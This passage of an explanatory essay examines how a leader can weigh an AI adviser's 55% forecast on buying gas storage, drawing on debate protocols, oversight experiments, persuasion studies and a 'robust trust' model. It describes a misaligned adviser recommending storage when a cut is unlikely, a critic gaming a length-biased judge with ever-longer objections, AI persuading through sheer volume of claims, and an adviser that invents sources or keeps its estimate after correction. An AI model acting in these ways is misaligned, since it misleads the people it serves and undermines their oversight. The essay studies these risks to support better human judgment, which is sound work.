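5. The prover picks the group where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and they repeat the process. The estimator now gives each of the eight tasks a 96% chance.
6. The prover picks one task, and a person judges it. If the person decides that the task will finish on time, the estimator was only 4 points too low, so the prover gains little.

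Later rounds count for more, so that an honest prover can make up for points it lost earlier. The estimator can reject the schedule without knowing which task will slip, as the engineer did. To beat the estimator, the prover has to find a place where the estimator's probabilities are clearly wrong or contradict each other.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can secure a minimum average score against any estimator if it can answer every part of the question and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average score low, even if the argument is unstable and neither side can find the error. That estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the amount is feasible if each claim is split into only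 a few parts. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the prover should therefore answer nearly all questions correctly.

### What stability requires

Suppose each part has at most a chance ε of differing from what the argument assumes. The argument is *ρ-stable* if the chance that this changes the conclusion is never more than ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds do. The claim is false only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are wrong. This gives ρ = 4, so a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the claim. In an argument where all 64 steps must be true, ρ = 64, and a 1% doubt about each step can create a 64% doubt about the conclusion.

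The storage schedule is that kind of argument, so an honest adviser with a perfect schedule could lose the debate too. The game rejects correct but unstable arguments because it provides no way to distinguish them from false ones.

The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version. This was an ordinary mistake, since experts could locate it, but it shows that even a published proof can have a hidden error in its central step.

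*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the game that handles the same kinds of question with stronger guarantees. The critic either shows that the argument is too unstable, in which case the other side loses at once, or examines a part chosen at random. Suppose a debater claims that most published papers support her, and puts the share at two thirds. If most actually don't, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts, and eleven random checks would expose her about 96% of the time. But if she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error among those 50 could overturn her majority, and the critic would have to check 48 of them for a similar chance of finding it. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that relies only on asking people to judge individual claims can do fundamentally better.

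Both games assume that everyone agrees beforehand on how the parts determine the whole, for example by majority vote. The gas recommendation has no such rule. The adviser and the analyst accept the same premises but arrive at 55% and 30% because they disagree about how to combine them. The games also assume that the person's judgment at the end is right. A person can judge whether a digger will arrive in May more reliably than whether the supplier would give up revenue for political leverage.

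### Whether debate helps judges in practice

A leader with one AI adviser is like the judge in what researchers call *consultancy*, where a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant model had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

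Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in five experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. But the debate group started lower, and its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

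When Carro and colleagues combined group members' separate answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate together added nothing. The prime minister could therefore have several staff members read the arguments and write down their verdicts before anyone talks.

AI judges are less predictable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges with strong prior beliefs assessed claims about COVID-19. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges playing similar people were right 78.5% of the time.

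A critic may help as much as a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, but had no clear effect in the other two. The score, macro-F1, averages how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Almost all the improvement came from one critique, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

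Longer critiques can mislead a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge's verdicts (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Adding a critic raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept the judge reliable for much longer during training. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this.

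All these tasks had known answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges. Strategic questions usually don't, and a judge who learns to spot a bug in a program may be no better at judging a supplier's intentions. The experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues gave each debater about 300 words, too few for a 64-step argument. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge only whether the final answer was right, so a debater could win with faulty reasoning for a correct answer.

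### What to ask for instead of a longer argument

When a leader doubts a recommendation, an AI can easily write another fifty pages defending it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we should trust an argument only if it is short enough for us to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. The leader can ask for an argument that is both short and robust.

She should first ask for fewer steps. The table assumes that her staff have made each step 99% certain, that errors are independent, and that the chance of a supply cut is 55% if every step is right and 20% otherwise.

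| Steps that must all be right (invented) | Chance that they are | Chance of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 53% |
| 20 | 82% | 49% |
| 50 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |

With 100 steps, the chance of a cut is just under the one-third threshold, so the storage is no longer worth buying even though every step has passed a thorough check. This problem applies to steps that need judgment. A calculation can have thousands of steps if a computer can check them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for the rest.

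Next, she should ask whether the conclusion still holds after small changes. The adviser could redesign the schedule so that the storage is ready even if any five of the 64 tasks run late. If each task is still 96% likely to finish on time, the chance of being ready rises from 10% to about 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because one bad winter or one bankrupt contractor can delay many tasks at once.

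Her staff can test the purchase in the same way. At a 55% chance of a cut, lowering the avoided losses by 5% reduces the average gain from 1.3 billion to about 1.1 billion, and buying is still clearly right. At a 35% chance, the gain is only 0.1 billion, and the same change turns it into a small loss. She shouldn't let a long argument persuade her to buy in the second case, because a small error anywhere in it could reverse the answer.

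She should also ask for separate arguments for the same judgment. If 30 steps, each 99% certain, form a single chain, the chance that all are right is 74%. If the adviser can arrange them as three separate ten-step arguments, any one of which would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 99.9%, provided their errors are independent. For the supply cut, one argument might start from how often comparable disputes end in a cut, another from the supplier's finances, and a third from what insurers charge to cover an interruption. If all three depend on the energy ministry's cable, their errors are not independent, and a mistake in the cable could undermine all of them.

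The engineer's conclusion rests on the record of ten similar projects, which doesn't depend on any of the 64 tasks, so the adviser can't answer him by describing the tasks in more detail. It has to explain why this project should go better than those ten, and that explanation may be short enough for her staff to check.

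## Deciding how far to trust and act on the advice

By now some premises have passed the staff's checks, one or two have failed, and nobody could test the rest. The prime minister has to use these results to decide on 2 billion of gas storage. She should also be wary of how the checks have affected her judgment, because several experiments suggest that trust in a claim can rise for poor reasons.

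### What citations and true premises do to trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether people trust an AI's answer more when it comes with references. They showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and inflation. People rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and other qualities on a seven-point scale. References raised average trust by 0.09 points. People trusted answers in which the researchers had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one about as much as answers with sound links.

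The effect is small, about 1.5% of the scale's range, and the experiment tested showing references, not checking them. Still, Li and Aral found no evidence that people noticed the bad links, even though those who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each question. Unlike references, colours showing how confident the AI was in each passage lowered trust, by 0.16 points. People may therefore trust an adviser less if it marks its weak points than if it hides them.

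*The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) comes closer to the prime minister's problem. In its first experiment, 287 people read a social media post made up of a premise, the word "therefore" and a conclusion. One post began with the true statement that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses, and concluded that "sustainability is about choosing the environment over people". People found posts with a true premise more truthful, and whether the conclusion was true made no significant difference to how truthful they found the post.

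Posts with a true premise followed by a false conclusion scored higher than posts with a false premise followed by a true conclusion, although both kinds are half true. The raters were judging the whole post, so a middling score for a half-true one might be reasonable, but that doesn't explain why one kind scored higher than the other.

A second experiment, with 425 people and posts about genetically modified crops, found the effect at first only among people who were good at recognising nonsense. The researchers suggest that these readers judge the premise and then apply the same verdict to the rest of the post. If so, careful readers are the ones at risk. A note explaining what was wrong with the post lowered everyone's ratings, but the careful readers still favoured posts with a true premise. A prime minister who has just learned that the contract report is true may likewise be too quick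 to accept that a cut is therefore likely.

### More information, more confidence

In a 1973 talk to a finance institute, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study of expert horse-race handicappers. They chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they most wanted from a list of 88, then predicted each race four times, with more facts each time. Collins reports the results in *Additional information*.

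| Facts about each horse | Winners they picked | Winners they expected to pick |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 17% | 24% |
| 40 | 17% | Over 30% |

There were ten horses in each race, so the handicappers did better than chance, but all of their skill came from the first five facts. The figures may be provisional, because Slovic said the study was still under way (quoted in Big Al, 2020, *Study of Horse Handicappers*). *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2013) reports the same pattern in three studies. As people got more information, their confidence rose more than their accuracy, apparently because they didn't allow for their limited ability to use it. Collins notes that more information does improve accuracy on some problems.

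Unlike adding a fact, checking a premise can remove an error. But many confirmed premises may make the prime minister overconfident, as the 40 facts did the handicappers. To guard against this, she can write down her estimate before she sees the results, then work out how far each result should change it. If she gives the adviser's judgment 70% weight, confirming the contract report should raise her estimate of a cut from 40% to 44.5%. If her estimate rises to 60% instead, something other than the evidence has influenced it.

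### Persuasion by volume

Talking to the adviser may distort her judgment more than reading its report. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

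The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could hardly tell when an AI or a person was misleading them. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and people's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05.

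Thirteen averages can't prove that the number of claims causes the persuasion. The participants were online volunteers with no staff to check things for them, and the AI had instructions to persuade. But the result is a good reason for the prime minister to read a short written case, with a word limit, before she talks to the adviser.

She might also wait before deciding. Hackenburg and colleagues found that five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They didn't measure how much it fell over a few days, though, and an opinion isn't necessarily more accurate once the effect has faded.

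### How much weight the synthesis would need

The prime minister can calculate how much she would have to trust the 55% chance of a cut for buying to make sense, even though nobody can tell her whether that figure is right.

Let *a* be the adviser's figure, *b* the base rate and *w* the weight she gives the adviser, with the rest going to the base rate. Her own estimate is then *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. Let *t* be the break-even chance, which is the cost of the storage divided by the loss it would avoid. Buying pays when her estimate is above *t*, that is, when

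*w* > (*t* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

In the invented case, this is (0.333 − 0.20) / (0.55 − 0.20), or about 38%. So she should buy if she thinks the adviser's judgment deserves more than 38% of the weight, with the rest going to the record of comparable disputes.

That is still a judgment, but she has some evidence for it, such as the adviser's forecasting record and whether its estimates change sensibly when the file changes. She can also express other people's opinions in the same terms. The analyst who accepts every premise and puts the chance at 30% is in effect giving the adviser's figure 29% weight, which is too little to justify buying.

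The formula also shows what checking premises achieves. The contract report was 80% likely to be true before anyone checked it, which lowers the adviser's figure to 48%. A 10% chance that builders finish the storage late lowers the average loss the storage avoids from 6 billion to 5.4 billion, which raises the break-even chance to 37%.

| What the staff have confirmed (invented) | Adviser's figure | Break-even chance | Weight needed |
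|---|---|---|---|
| Neither premise | 48% | 37% | 61% |
| The contract report | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| The building time | 48% | 33% | 48% |
| Both | 55% | 33% | 38% |

Confirming both premises lowers the required weight from 61% to 38%. Checking the premises further can't lower it more, because true premises can support at most 55% on the adviser's own reading of them.

The required weight also depends heavily on the stakes. The next table keeps the price of storage at 2 billion and varies the loss that storage would avoid.

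| Loss avoided, in billions (invented) | Break-even chance | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | No weight is enough |
| 4 | 50% | 86% |
| 5 | 40% | 57% |
| 6 | 33% | 38% |
| 8 | 25% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | None |

A leader needs less certainty here when more is at stake, contrary to what people often say, because a larger loss from a cut is worth insuring against on weaker evidence. The purchase breaks even on the base rate alone if the loss would be 10 billion, but at 3 billion she shouldn't buy even if she trusts the adviser completely.

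### Acting in stages

The prime minister can often reduce how much she needs to trust the adviser by splitting the decision into stages. Suppose the first set of tanks, which would supply homes and hospitals, costs 0.5 billion and would avoid 2 billion of losses in a cut. The remaining tanks cost 1.5 billion and would avoid the other 4 billion. Buying the first set breaks even at a 25% chance of a cut, so she needs to give the adviser's figure only 14% weight. Buying the rest breaks even at 37.5%, which requires 50% weight. If she gives the figure 30% weight, she should buy only the first set, which gains about 0.1 billion on average.

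Being able to reverse a decision helps in a similar way. If the government could sell the tanks for 0.5 billion when no cut came, the break-even chance for the full purchase would fall from 33% to 27%, and the required weight from 38% to 21%.

She could also pay to keep the choice open. On the earlier figures for parliament's vote on the supplier's terms, the adviser's estimate before the vote is 45%, so buying now is justified only if she gives the adviser's view at least 53% weight. If she instead pays a builder 50 million to stay available until the vote, and buys only after a rejection, the required weight falls to 42%, even with the fee included.

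Staging works only if she is free to stop. Once the first tanks are built, the builder and the local member of parliament will press her to buy the rest, and ministers may not want to admit that they bought too little or too much. Two small contracts may also cost more than one large one, and the supplier could cut deliveries before the second stage is ready.

### When the adviser may be working against its user

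The weight rule assumes that a bad adviser is merely uninformative, so the prime minister can fall back on the base rate. But a *misaligned* adviser, whose aims differ from hers, could give advice that is worse than none, such as recommending storage precisely when a cut is unlikely.

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) models this danger. With some known probability, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports its estimate. Otherwise it can report anything. The decision-maker chooses the rule that gives her the best average result if a misaligned adviser does as much damage as it can. Dworczak and Smolin explain that she is this cautious because she can't rule anything out, not because she assumes the AI is hostile.

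They prove that the best rule always has the same form. The decision-maker sets a *trust region*, a range of reports that she takes at face value, and treats any report outside it as if it were at the edge. This protects her because a misaligned adviser does the most damage with extreme reports, and the rule limits her response to them.

The equations are easy to solve when she starts at 50%, an honest adviser's estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the harm from acting on a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error.

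| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None, so she ignores the adviser |
| 70% | 39% to 61% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even a decision-maker who is 90% sure that the adviser is aligned should act on a report of 95% as if it were 76%. On questions with more than two possible answers, a misaligned adviser may find it harder to cancel out honest reports. In some cases with ten possible answers, advice is worth having even when the chance that the adviser is aligned is just above 10%.

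A trust region like this suits decisions of degree, such as how much gas to store. When the choice is only whether to buy, and the decision-maker has no information of her own, Dworczak and Smolin find that she should generally either follow the adviser completely or ignore it.

In the gas case, suppose an honest adviser would report a 55% chance of a cut in 30% of disputes like this one and a 5% chance in the rest, which averages out at the base rate of 20%. Following an honest adviser gains 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 billion on average. A misaligned adviser does the most harm by recommending storage only when the true chance is 5%, which loses 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19 billion. If *α* is the chance that the adviser is aligned, following it pays only when

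0.39*α* > 1.19(1 − *α*),

or when *α* is above 75%. A prime minister who is 60% sure of the adviser would buy under the weight rule and refuse under this one.

Under the model, her average result won't fall below the calculated level, whatever a misaligned adviser does. The winter may still not be warm, because even an honest adviser can be wrong. The guarantee also depends on her knowing how likely the adviser is to be aligned and how informative honest advice would be. She learns little about the adviser's alignment by checking premises, because a misaligned adviser can pass every check and mislead only in its conclusion. The model is most useful to her as a second test. If buying is justified only under the weight rule, the decision depends on her belief that the adviser isn't working against her, and she should ask her staff what supports that belief.

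### When one failed premise is enough

Suppose the staff find that the country has more gas in stock than the adviser stated, so storage would avoid 5 billion of losses instead of 6. The prime minister would still buy if she fully trusted the adviser's 55%, but the weight she needs to give that figure to justify buying has risen from 38% to 57%.

The error is also evidence about the adviser's reliability. With the earlier figures, a failed check lowers the weight she gives its judgment from 70% to 49%. That takes the weight from well above the threshold to below it, so buying would lose about 0.14 billion on average. The error therefore reverses the decision, even though the premise looked harmless when the staff changed it and nothing else.

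A leader shouldn't throw out a whole report because of one error. If each of its 200 claims has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 87% chance that at least one is, so a leader who rejected every report with an error would reject most reports like it. If the error is an ordinary slip, such as a stock figure from last month's table, the staff should correct it, ask again in a fresh conversation and recalculate the required weight.

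She should stop relying on the report altogether if the adviser invented a source. An adviser that misreads a document has been careless, but one that cites a contract or a football match that never existed has given her no reason to believe anything she hasn't checked herself. She should also stop relying on the report if the errors all favour one option. Careless mistakes should be equally likely to favour either option, so the chance that six of them would all favour buying is 1 in 64.

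A third reason is that, when the staff tell the adviser that the contract report is false, it keeps its estimate at 55% and gives new arguments for it.

Ending reliance on the adviser means dropping the 55% estimate and every unchecked claim. The confirmed premises are still true, so the staff can give those to another analyst and ask for a new estimate. If the fault lies with a source instead, such as the energy ministry's files, replacing the AI won't help, and the staff should recheck everything that came from that source.

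### What to tell the leader

The staff's statement should separate what they confirmed, what failed, what they did not check, and what depends on the adviser alone, because a single overall grade would hide these differences. It should begin with the part that nobody could check, since a true opening can lend credibility to whatever follows. This invented example assumes that the staff found the error in the stock figure.

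> The AI adviser recommends that you spend 2 billion on gas storage because it puts the chance of a supply cut within three years at 55%. That figure depends on the adviser's judgment alone, and we cannot check how it weighed the evidence. An analyst who read the same premises without seeing the figure said 30%, and five of 25 comparable disputes ended in a cut. The adviser used an old report that understated our gas stocks, so storage would save us 5 billion in a cut, not 6 billion. We could not test whether the supplier would give up revenue to gain political leverage, and parliament has not yet voted on the new terms. We spent two days looking for evidence against a cut and found none, but we had no access to the supplier's loan agreements. We confirmed from the contract papers that the supplier has reopened the transit contract. Independent engineers expect the storage to be ready in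 time. We recalculated the price of replacement gas and got the same figure. In a random sample of 30 other claims, we found one wrong date and no serious errors, but up to about 10% of the report's claims could still be seriously wrong. Buying all the storage makes sense only if you give the adviser's figure at least 57% weight against the record of past disputes. We would give it about half, which puts the chance of a cut at about 37%. We therefore suggest buying only the first stage, for 500 million, which makes sense if the adviser's figure gets at least 14% weight.

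The last paragraph lets her disagree with her staff about how much weight the adviser deserves. If she thinks it is 65%, she can see that this would justify the full purchase, and they can argue about that number instead of the whole report. The staff should attach the premise table and the model version so that someone else can repeat the checks.

### Whether partial checks give false assurance

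Some people would object that even this statement could do harm, because a leader who hears that the contract, the price and 29 of 30 sampled claims were correct will trust the 55% more, although none of those checks tested it. The experiments on references and half-truths support that worry, but they tested members of the public reading search answers and social media posts, not leaders who had read a plain statement of what nobody had checked.

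Others reply that leaders have always relied on experts in this way. A president who read one of Sherman Kent's estimates couldn't check how Kent's analysts had weighed a thousand reports. If governments rejected advice whenever they couldn't check how the evidence was combined, they would reject most of the advice they get from people.

A leader can't reasonably demand a fully checkable judgment from an AI when no human adviser could supply one. But she has grounds for trusting a human expert that she may lack with an AI. She may have watched an official handle similar disputes for 20 years, and he knows that a bad mistake could end his career. Different officials also make different mistakes, whereas a government that uses one model in every ministry could get the same mistake from all of them. However, her staff can retest an AI on an edited file, which they can't do with an analyst who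 remembers the original.

A high score on Blasch and colleagues' scorecard for AI systems would help the prime minister's staff check premises, but she couldn't use it to determine how much weight the 55% deserves.

Whether a partial check helps or harms depends largely on what the leader would have done without it. If the prime minister would have bought the storage anyway, checking the contract report is worth 160 million, because it stops her from buying on a false report. Now suppose that the synthesis deserves only 20% weight, and that without a check she would rightly have refused. If the check confirms the contract, the chance of a cut is 27%, and buying would lose 380 million on average. If the report passes the check 80% of the time, and she buys whenever it does, the check costs her about 300 million on average.

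Her staff can find out which of these is closer to the truth. Before she reads each statement, they ask what she estimates and what she would decide. Afterwards they ask again and compare the change in her estimate with the change the results justify. If she regularly moves 15 points when the calculation supports 5, she is taking false assurance from the checks, and the staff should include that comparison in the next statement.
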